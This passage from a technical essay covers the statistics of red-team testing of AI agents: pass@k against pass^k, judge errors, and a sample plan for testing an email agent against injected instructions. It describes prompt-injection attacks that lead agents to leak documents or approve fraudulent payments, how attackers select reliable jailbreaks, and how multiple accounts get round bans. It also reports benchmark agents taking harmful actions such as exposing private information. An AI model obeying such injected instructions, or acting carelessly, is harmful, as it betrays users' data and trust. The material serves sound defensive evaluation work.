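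PAIR, for example, fell from 96% with one verdict to 80% with ten. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

The drop in the first row probably comes from the judge's inconsistency, not from unreliable jailbreaks. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, the drop disappeared for every combination of attack, model and judge. If each verdict had been about a new answer from the target model, some of the drop should have remained. The ten verdicts were therefore almost certainly about the same answer, and the drop of 12 to 24 points measures how often the judge's verdict changed.

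It also isn't clear that ten verdicts are more accurate than one. With a ten-verdict re-test, Crescendo's success rate fell from 86% to 32% when the judge's temperature went from 0 to 1. A judge that recognised each of those answers as harmful a little over 90% of the time would be enough to cause this, because few answers would then get ten harmful verdicts in a row. (The paper's introduction describes the 54 points as an inflation of the one-verdict rate, which contradicts the results.)

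The size of the test is uncertain too, because Monteuuis and colleagues mention a set of 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. Nearly all their published rates are multiples of two percentage points, which fits 10 prompts with five runs each. In that case, PAIR's 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%, even if all 50 results were independent.

### The formula for an unbroken run

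In an appendix, Monteuuis and colleagues adapt the model that Feng and colleagues used for pass@k. Their version assumes a new attempt on the target each time, but the re-test results depend on the judge, so they don't test the adapted model.

The derivation is the same as for pass@k, except that we multiply the beta density by p^k instead of (1 − p)^k. This replaces α with α + k, so

pass^k = B(α + k, β) / B(α, β)

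As a product, this is

α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, given that all earlier ones have succeeded. This chance rises as the run continues, because a long run of successes is evidence that the task is easy.

For the Beta(0.4, 4) example used earlier, pass^10 is about 0.02%, while pass@10 is about 41%. If every task had the mean rate of 9.1%, ten successes in a row would happen about once in 26 billion runs. Because the rates vary across tasks, they happen about once in 4,300 runs.

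Only 1.6% of the tasks have a success rate above 50%, but they account for 96% of pass^10. Pass@k over many attempts depends instead on the tasks with low success rates. The 30% of tasks with success rates below 1% make up about 89% of the tasks that still have no success after 100 attempts.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) shows the same contrast for large k. Pass^k falls in proportion to k^(−β), while the share of tasks with no success falls in proportion to k^(−α), as given earlier. In the example, increasing k from 10 to 100 cuts pass^k from 1 in 4,300 to 1 in 24 million.

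The two measures can therefore rank models differently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results from 20 attempts by each model at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%.

#### Estimating it from a test

Using each task's observed rate makes estimates of pass^k too high and estimates of pass@k too low. An attack that works 90% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five attempts of a short test. If it does, the evaluator would estimate pass^60 as 100%, when the true value is 0.2%.

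Tironi and colleagues compared this shortcut with a fitted beta distribution, or a mixture of several, on mathematics and science questions. With ten attempts per question, the average error for pass^60 was 12 percentage points for the shortcut and 5 for the fit. They recommend the combinatorial estimator instead when the test has enough attempts for it.

Most safety tests would be harder to fit, because attacks rarely have success rates near 100%. If the success rates of 159 requests were drawn from Beta(0.4, 4), only two or three would be above 50%, and the estimate of pass^10 would depend almost entirely on those requests.

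#### How a selective search finds reliable attacks

The same formula shows what an attacker gains by raising the acceptance threshold. Suppose the success rates of candidate attacks follow a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution, and the attacker drops a candidate as soon as it fails.

| Successes in a row required | Candidates searched on average | Average success rate of the attack kept | Chance of ten more successes in a row |
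|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 26% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 470 | 57% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 4,300 | 72% | 8.6% |

An attack selected after one success will usually be unreliable. Requiring ten successes produces a much more reliable attack, but the attacker has to search about 400 times as many candidates. Even then, the attack will probably fail at least once in its next ten attempts.

### Who needs an unbroken run

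Pass^k applies to an attacker who must succeed on every attempt. Suppose a thief tricks a company's AI agent into approving one small fraudulent payment a day, and the first refusal would start an investigation. An attack that works 95% of the time has a 21% chance of working 30 days in a row. At 99%, the chance is 74%.

An attack must also work every time if someone sells or shares it with a promise that it will, or if each buyer gets only one try. If buyers can retry, a much less reliable attack is enough. An attack that works half the time will succeed at least once in five tries for 97% of buyers.

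If an attacker has only one attempt, neither measure is necessary. The per-attempt success rate is the right quantity to estimate for a single email to an assistant whose owner will block the sender after any suspicious message, for example.

Many attacks are chains of different steps. To estimate a chain's success rate, the evaluator should multiply the success rates of its steps, each measured on attempts in which the earlier steps succeeded. If three steps succeed 90%, 60% and 20% of the time, the chain succeeds 10.8% of the time. Cubing the average rate would give 18%, which is too high because averaging understates how much the weakest step lowers the chain's success rate.

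If the attacker gets ten independent tries at the last step without repeating the others, the chance of completing that step rises from 20% to 89%, and the chance of completing the chain rises to 48%. This calculation uses pass@10 for the last step and the per-attempt rate for the other two.

### Why pass^k makes a poor safety limit

A stolen password or a correct recipe for a weapon does its harm the first time an attacker obtains it, so a limit on the attacker's pass^k would be far too lenient for such cases. If a company required pass^10 to be below 1%, an attack that works 63% of the time would meet that limit, although ten attempts would almost certainly include at least one success.

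The limit also gets easier to meet as k grows, even though an attacker with 100 attempts is more dangerous than one with ten. If the company required that fewer than 1% of runs contain 100 successful attacks in a row, it could release a model that fails 95% of the time.

Monteuuis and colleagues argue that a jailbreak that works reliably is more dangerous than one that succeeds once by chance. That is true, but the reliable jailbreak also has a higher per-attempt rate and a higher pass@k, so pass^k isn't needed to tell which is worse. Pass^k mainly makes the less reliable jailbreak seem negligible, which it may not be if the attacker can retry.

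Applying pass^k to safe behaviour avoids the problem. Li, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *BARC-Bench*, gave AI agents 110 ordinary office tasks in which a careless action could do harm, such as revealing an employee's resignation in a shared calendar. Each agent tried every task five times, and a task counted as safe only if all five attempts were safe. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 72.7%. The results for two other models show how much the choice matters:

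| Model | Tasks with at least one unsafe attempt | Tasks with five unsafe attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.4% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 90.9% | 48.2% |

DeepSeek looks safer if a task counts as failed only when all five attempts are unsafe, but it did something harmful at least once on more of the tasks. Li and colleagues are right to count a single unsafe attempt as a failure here, because a later safe attempt doesn't undo the harm.

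Other security benchmarks use equivalent measures under different names. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) applies pass^k to the agent's success in resisting attacks, while *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) applies pass@k to the attacker's success. Readers have to check whose success a benchmark counts before comparing its results with a limit.

### Mistakes by the judge

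Requiring more than one verdict is more useful as a check on the judge, because false positives accumulate over attempts. If the judge's mistakes are independent and its false-positive rate is 0.5% per attempt, an impossible task has a 39% chance of looking solved at least once in 100 attempts. To keep that chance below 1%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older model, 100 times without any jailbreak. A check for refusal phrases found at least one success on every request, but some of the answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent. A model that judged the content found at least one success on 50% of the requests, and an informal reading by one of the researchers put the figure at about 42%.

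An evaluator who knows the false-positive rate could try to correct the total. If F is the chance that an impossible task looks solved, and the judge never misses a task that really was solved, then

true share = (observed share − F) / (1 − F)

With F at 39% and half of all tasks apparently solved, the true share is about 17%. But this estimate is very sensitive to the judge's false-positive rate. If the rate were 0.4% instead of 0.5%, the estimate would be 25%, and at 0.6% it would be 9%. Checking the apparent successes themselves is usually better.

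#### Judging the same answer again

If the judge's mistakes are random, a second verdict on the same answer removes most of them. The chance that an impossible task looks solved within 100 attempts falls from 39% to 0.25% when an answer needs two verdicts of "harmful" to count as a success. Requiring ten gains almost nothing more and discards many real successes. A judge that recognises a harmful answer 90% of the time would keep 81% of real successes with two verdicts and only 35% with ten.

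Judging an answer repeatedly doesn't help if it fools the judge every time. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. According to the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The text gives the harmful share as 78%, but the two percentages appear to be swapped.) For some requests, several other judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. Setting a judge's temperature to zero, as in *The Great Pretender*, makes its verdicts repeatable but not more accurate.

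Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several apparently harmful answers per request instead of stopping at the first, so that a human reviewer has more chances to find a real success. Without that review, the number of apparently harmful answers is weak evidence that an attack worked, because a judge with a 0.5% false-positive rate would flag about ten answers in 2,000 attempts at an impossible task.

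#### Running the attack again

Running a successful attack again to get a new answer tests whether the success is repeatable, not whether the original success was real. An attack that works 1% of the time has only a 1% chance of passing a single re-run. If the evaluator deletes every success that doesn't repeat, almost all such attacks will disappear from the results, even though an attacker who tried any one of them 100 times would probably succeed at least once.

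Real successes can be this rare. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found that for many problems, correct answers were rare. Those answers were still correct, just as a working exploit remains usable even if the model never writes another one.

The evaluator should therefore check the original output, for example by running the exploit or asking an expert to read the answer, and keep the success if it was genuine. Re-runs are still useful for estimating the attack's success rate, with the failures included, but confirming a rare success this way takes many runs. With the judge that wrongly passes 0.5% of failures, an attack that works 1% of the time would appear to work about 1.5% of the time, and an impossible one 0.5%. An evaluator would need about 600 more runs for an 80% chance of telling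 them apart, while an expert might need to read only one answer.

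## A worked analysis plan and the number of trials it needs

In this invented example, a company wants to sell an AI agent that reads customers' email and can open their files. Attackers could send emails with hidden instructions for the agent to forward a private document. The company will release the agent only if a test shows, with 95% confidence, that an attacker's chance of success is below 10%. The same calculations work for other tests.

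The confidence requirement is that an agent whose true risk is 10% or more should pass the test at most 5% of the time. An evaluator might need 2, 29, 285 or 2,844 attempts to meet this requirement, depending on what "an attacker's chance of success" means, so the plan has to describe the attacker first.

### Specifying the attacker

| Question | Answer in this plan | Effect on the analysis |
|---|---|---|
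| What is one attempt? | One email, from its arrival until the agent has finished with it | Fixes what the evaluator counts |
| How many attempts does the attacker have? | Ten | The target quantity is pass@10 |
| Does the attacker learn between attempts? | Yes, from the agent's replies | The evaluator has to test whole series of ten |
| Can the attacker recognise success? | Yes, the document arrives | One success in ten is enough |
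| Who chooses the task? | Someone else assigns one document to steal | The average over tasks is the relevant risk |
| What happens if the company detects an attempt? | Nothing before the tenth email | The attacker can use the whole budget |

The attacker's budget is ten emails, because the company's mail filter blocks any unknown sender after ten messages and the attacker is assumed to have only one address. Assuming a single address may understate the risk, and so may assuming that someone other than the attacker chooses the task. Dropping either assumption would make the test much larger. The last answer in the table may instead overstate the risk, because a ban before the tenth email could only lower it.

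The ten attempts cover only the use of an attack. The red team should develop its attacks on other tasks, as CAISI's staff did.

### What official guidance asks for

Several of these questions appear in official documents, but evaluators have to choose the numbers themselves. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary.

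According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats the number of trials per test item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and notes that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on the best or worst case. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they ran each task five times in their study of 14 models. Their aim was to find out whether agents behave inconsistently, which five runs can show, but five runs reveal little about rare failures. After five attempts without a success, the per-attempt success rate could still be as high as 45%.

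In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, built on the NIST draft. Its *Best Practice* (2026) warns that pass@k results depend on the number of attempts, and that choosing between pass@k and an average changes what a test measures. It asks evaluators to document the number of trials and how they combine them. It also recommends a power analysis, which calculates how large a test must be to have a good chance of giving a clear answer. But it excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, so it doesn't cover the test in this plan.

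The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most serious risks from general-purpose AI and, according to the European Commission, concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The Code lists "large enough sample sizes", statistical power and repeated runs under different conditions as ways to show that a result is accurate, but its definition doesn't specify how large a sample must be. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises another requirement, that testers' methods must match the capabilities of potential misusers, with examples that include computing budgets and rate limits. A developer that follows this requirement should be able to say which attackers its attempt budget represents.

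The Code does describe one attacker in detail, though for a different purpose. It defines "non-state external threats" to an organisation as operations by the equivalent of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. If one attempt cost €10, the full budget would buy 100,000 attempts. By the method below, a test against such an attacker would need about 2.8 million attempts.

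### The number of attempts without a success

The simplest rule is that the agent passes only if every attack in the test fails. Consider a single task first, with independent attempts and a fixed per-attempt success rate p. The risk over k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which equals 10% when

(1 − p)^k = 0.9

An agent exactly at this limit gets through a test of n attempts without a successful attack with probability

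(1 − p)^n = 0.9^(n/k)

The evaluator wants this probability to be no more than 5%, so

n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) = 28.43 × k

Rounding up gives these numbers:

| Quantity that must be below 10% | Highest per-attempt rate that meets the limit | Attempts needed, all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Per-attempt success rate | 10% | 29 |
| pass@10 | 1.05% | 285 |
| pass@100 | 0.105% | 2,844 |
| pass^10 | 79.4% | 2 |

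The pass^10 row uses p^10 = 0.1 as its limit, which corresponds to a per-attempt success rate of 79.4%. At that rate, two attempts in a row would both fail only 4.2% of the time, so two failures are enough evidence that the rate is below the limit. They would be useless as evidence about an attacker who needs to get one document only once.

For pass@k, the evaluator needs about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker has. If the company lowered its limit from 10% to 1%, the evaluator would need about 298 times as many.

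#### Allowing one or two successes

A rule that allows no successes will often reject an agent that is well within the limit. An agent with a true pass@10 of 5%, half the limit, has a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in 285 attempts.

The evaluator can allow one success if the test is larger. An agent at the limit then passes if it has no successes or exactly one, so n has to satisfy

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

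With p at 1.05%, this takes 451 attempts.

| Successes allowed | Attempts | Chance of passing if pass@10 is 5% | Chance of passing if pass@10 is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 285 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 451 | 33% | 92% |
| 2 | 599 | 41% | 98% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before the test. If the evaluator started with 285 attempts and, after exactly one success, continued to 451 and used the second row, the agent would have two chances to pass. An agent exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time, so the result would no longer have 95% confidence.

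The judge's mistakes also affect the plan. False positives accumulate, so somebody has to check every apparent success. Missed successes are harder to notice because nobody normally reviews hundreds of failures. If the judge misses one real success in five, the evaluator needs 356 attempts for pass@10 instead of 285.

### Single attempts or blocks of ten

The attacker in this plan reads the agent's replies and adapts the next email to them, so the ten attempts aren't independent. The evaluator can account for this by treating each block of attempts as one trial. In each block, a red team sends up to ten emails, adapting as a real attacker would, and the block counts as one success if any email works.

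An agent at the limit has a 90% chance of completing a block without a success, so it completes 29 blocks without one with probability 0.9^29, or 4.7%. The evaluator therefore needs 29 blocks, or 290 attempts, only five more than the 285 single attempts. If the rule allows one successful block, the evaluator needs 46 blocks, or 460 attempts, compared with 451 single attempts.

An invented example shows the benefit of the five extra attempts. Suppose the first three emails in a series never succeed, because the attacker is still learning how the agent answers, and each later email succeeds 5% of the time. The chance of success over ten emails is 1 − 0.95^7, or 30%, which is three times the limit.

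If the evaluator sends 285 opening emails, each to a freshly reset agent, none can succeed, so the agent is certain to pass. The chance that all 29 blocks fail is about 1 in 33,000.

Blocks still have to be independent. The evaluator should reset the agent's memory between blocks and use a new sender each time, or the agent may become suspicious, as Fiu did. The red team's memory is harder to reset. Someone who has completed 20 blocks knows more than a newcomer with ten emails would. This makes the test harsher, so a pass remains good evidence, but a successful attack in a late block may overstate the risk from a newcomer. If all 29 blocks use versions of one idea, the effective number of attempts is much smaller than the total.

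Single attempts are faster to run because a script can send them all at once, whereas a block has to proceed one email at a time. They are adequate if the attacker gets no feedback and the agent doesn't remember earlier emails. The evaluator should use blocks for the attacker in this plan.

### When the attacker chooses the task

If the evaluator draws a new task at random for each block, 29 failed blocks put an upper bound on the average risk over all tasks of that kind. This average is the right measure of risk when an attacker has to steal one particular document that somebody else chose.

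An attacker who will accept any document can choose the weakest task. Suppose the product has 20 standard tasks, and attacks succeed 5% of the time on one of them and never on the other 19. An attacker who picks the weak task has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. An evaluator who spreads 285 attempts evenly over the 20 tasks makes about 14 on the weak one. All 14 fail 49% of the time, so the agent would pass almost half of such tests.

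To protect against this attacker, the evaluator needs an upper confidence bound below 10% for every task. If no attempts succeed, that takes 285 attempts per task, or 5,700 in total.

Each of the 20 tasks can be held to the same standard as a single task would be, as long as the agent passes only when all 20 tasks pass. If any task is over the limit, that task has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the agent also has at most a 5% chance. The evaluator would need a correction to publish a list of the individual tasks that passed, because if all 20 were at the limit, one would be expected to pass by luck.

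But a good agent is then very unlikely to pass. If the true pass@10 is only 1% on each task, the chance that no attack succeeds in 5,700 attempts is 0.3%. Allowing two successes per task raises the chance of passing to about 63%, but requires 11,980 attempts in total. This is probably the strongest practical reason not to use a zero-success rule for a long list of tasks.

#### More tasks or more repeats

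Even if an evaluator knows that none of 20 randomly chosen tasks is vulnerable, up to 14% of similar tasks could still be, at 95% confidence. More attempts on the same 20 tasks would not lower this upper limit. Lowering it to 10% takes 29 tasks with none vulnerable, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

The same limit applies to averages. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of error in an average success rate. With M tasks and N attempts on each, the variance is

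(variance of the true rates between tasks + average of p(1 − p) / N) / M

More attempts per task reduce only the second term inside the brackets, while more tasks reduce both. Their example simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, with each task's true rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 100%, and gave a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as if each came from a different task gave 2.5 points, which is far too low.

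Their formula also shows how an evaluator could spend the attempts better. These are the expected standard errors for the same spread of success rates:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error for new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 6.8 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 6.5 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 5.0 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |

Doubling the number of tasks while keeping the total number of attempts the same helps more than making five times as many attempts on the original tasks, which hardly helps. But the evaluator needs repeated attempts at each task to find out which tasks have a high pass@10, so 400 tasks with one attempt each would not be enough for that.

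Repeats are also enough if the 20 tasks are the only ones that matter, for example because the agent can do nothing else. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can then make the error as small as the evaluator likes. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST applied a generalised linear mixed model to results from 22 AI models. This kind of statistical model can estimate differences between questions as well as the effects of chance, and NIST found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. With very few successes, though, it would have little information on which to base its estimates.

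#### The variance of pass@k

For one task, Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance of the combinatorial estimator of pass@k. That estimator averages over all groups of k attempts, and two groups vary together when they share attempts. If two randomly chosen groups share exactly r attempts with probability w(r), the variance is

Σ w(r) × [(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)], summed over r from 1 to k

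where w(r) = C(k, r) × C(N − k, k − r) / C(N, k).

When N equals k, the formula reduces to pass@k × (1 − pass@k), the variance of a single yes-or-no result. For a task whose true pass@10 is 10%, the standard error falls as follows:

| Attempts on the task | Standard error of pass@10 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30 points |
| 20 | 21 points |
| 100 | 9 points |
| 285 | 5.5 points |

With 20 attempts, the error is twice the quantity being estimated, so an estimate for one task is almost useless for checking a 10% limit.

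The evaluator doesn't know p, so they would normally put the observed rate into the formula. If no attempt succeeds, the formula gives a standard error of zero. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. A report of "0% ± 0%" after 20 attempts would be misleading, since pass@10 could be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. The plan should use the upper confidence bound, which works even when no attempt succeeds.

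### When the company bans attackers

So far the attacker could always use all ten attempts. Suppose instead that there is no fixed limit, but the company detects 5% of attempts and bans the account immediately. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5%, and a success counts even if the company detects it, because the document has already gone.

Let s be the chance that an account succeeds before it is banned. Either the next attempt succeeds, or it fails without detection and leaves the attacker where they started:

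s = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) × s

where d is the chance of detection. Solving for s gives

s = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)) = 0.005 / 0.05475 = 9.1%

So one account is just within the company's limit. Without bans, the attacker would eventually succeed. But if the attacker opens ten accounts and the company can't connect them, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0913)^10 = 62%

More accounts also require a larger test. If the evaluator knows that the detection rate is 5%, showing that the risk is below 10% takes 541 failed attempts for one account and 5,659 for ten.

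These results depend on an accurate detection rate. If the rate is 2% instead of 5%, one account succeeds 20% of the time and at least one of ten succeeds 89% of the time. If the ban takes effect 20 attempts after detection, the risk from one account at 5% detection roughly doubles, to 18%. An evaluator should therefore measure detection in the same test as the attacks, with the real delay, rather than take a figure from the security team's documentation.

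The risk could be below or above 62% if the accounts are not independent. If the company recognises that ten accounts share a payment card and bans them together, the attacker gains little from the extra nine. If the attacker uses the first few accounts to learn what triggers detection, the later ones will last longer and the risk will be above 62%.

### One attempt budget or a whole curve

The plan fixes k at ten before the test because the number of attempts needed depends on k, so an evaluator who hasn't chosen it can't know when the test is large enough. Fixing k also stops anyone from choosing a flattering value afterwards. Three successes in 285 attempts could appear in a press release as 99% resistance to attacks, although the same result gives a pass@10 of about 10% and, if the rate stays constant, a pass@100 of about 65%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation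 and Science describes preregistration (agreeing on the method and objectives before collecting data) as best practice in AI evaluation.

The objection is that no single k describes all attackers. A budget of ten attempts may be realistic when the company writes the plan and far too low a few months later, after prices fall or somebody automates the attack. A single value can also hide how the difference between two systems changes with the number of attempts. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on five sets of business tasks. The trained version had a higher per-attempt rate in all five (62% against 48% in banking support, for example). At five attempts the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at 20 it had almost disappeared.

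Hariri, Samandar and colleagues found in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k often ranks models unstably when there are few trials. They recommend estimating the underlying success rate instead and giving a credible interval, a range that contains the rate with a stated probability. Their advice makes sense for ranking models on mathematics problems, but it would hardly change this plan for one task with a fixed rate. If every success rate is equally likely before the test, their approach needs 284 failures for the 10% limit on pass@10, one fewer than before. But, as the earlier ten-task example showed, an average rate over many tasks can't replace pass@k in a safety decision.

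A curve of pass@k against k solves the problem of different attackers, and for a single task it can come at no extra cost. If n independent attempts all fail, the upper confidence bound at any k is

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

After 285 failures, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success is 1.05% for one attempt, 10% for ten, 41% for 50 and 65% for 100. These figures all come from the same bound on p, so they hold simultaneously at 95% confidence. But they assume that p stays fixed, and blocks of ten attempts can't show what an adaptive attacker would do with the fiftieth email.

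It is better to fix one k for the release decision, because anyone given only a curve can find a point on it that supports what they already wanted to do. The evaluator should publish the number of attempts and successes on every task, so that others can draw the curve. For blocks, the evaluator should also publish which attempt succeeded.

### When the trials cost too much

Under a stricter version of the plan, if the attacker has 100 attempts and can choose among 20 tasks, the evaluator needs 56,880 attempts with no successes. At $10 per attempt, the test would cost $568,800. An attacker's 100 attempts would cost only $1,000, so the high cost of the test doesn't mean that attackers can't afford an attack.

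One option is to make fewer attempts and extrapolate, for example with the beta-binomial model. The report should name the model, give its fitted values and their uncertainty, and state the assumption that the attacker doesn't learn. Extrapolation works best when there are some successes to fit. If 100 attempts on a task all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 3%, which means up to a 95% chance of at least one success in the next 100. If a model predicts a much lower risk, the report should state that the prediction rests mostly on the model's assumptions.

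Another option is to assume a smaller attempt budget for the attacker. Reducing it from 100 to 20 cuts the number of test attempts needed per task from 2,844 to 569. This is legitimate if the company has evidence that attackers are limited to the smaller budget, such as measured ban rates or a limit it enforces across linked accounts. A budget chosen because the evaluator could pay for only 569 attempts per task doesn't reflect the risk.

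If neither option is justified, the evaluator should report the result as inconclusive. For the original pass@10 limit on one task with 285 single attempts, the outcomes would be:

| Successful attempts | Conclusion at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Risk is below 10% |
| 1 to 6 | Inconclusive |
| 7 or more | Risk is above 10% |

The company should also decide beforehand what it will do after an inconclusive result. If the agent could cause serious harm, it seems reasonable to delay the release or add safeguards and test again. Otherwise a company could get any product approved by making the test too small to find a problem.

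Even a fairly large test can give a result in this middle range. In Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5, which was already organized in blocks of ten, attackers succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios (8.5%). If those scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, the upper confidence bound would be about 14%, and the test would be inconclusive against this plan's 10% limit. If the true rate were 8.5%, Anthropic would need about 2,400 scenarios to have an 80% chance of showing that it was below 10%.
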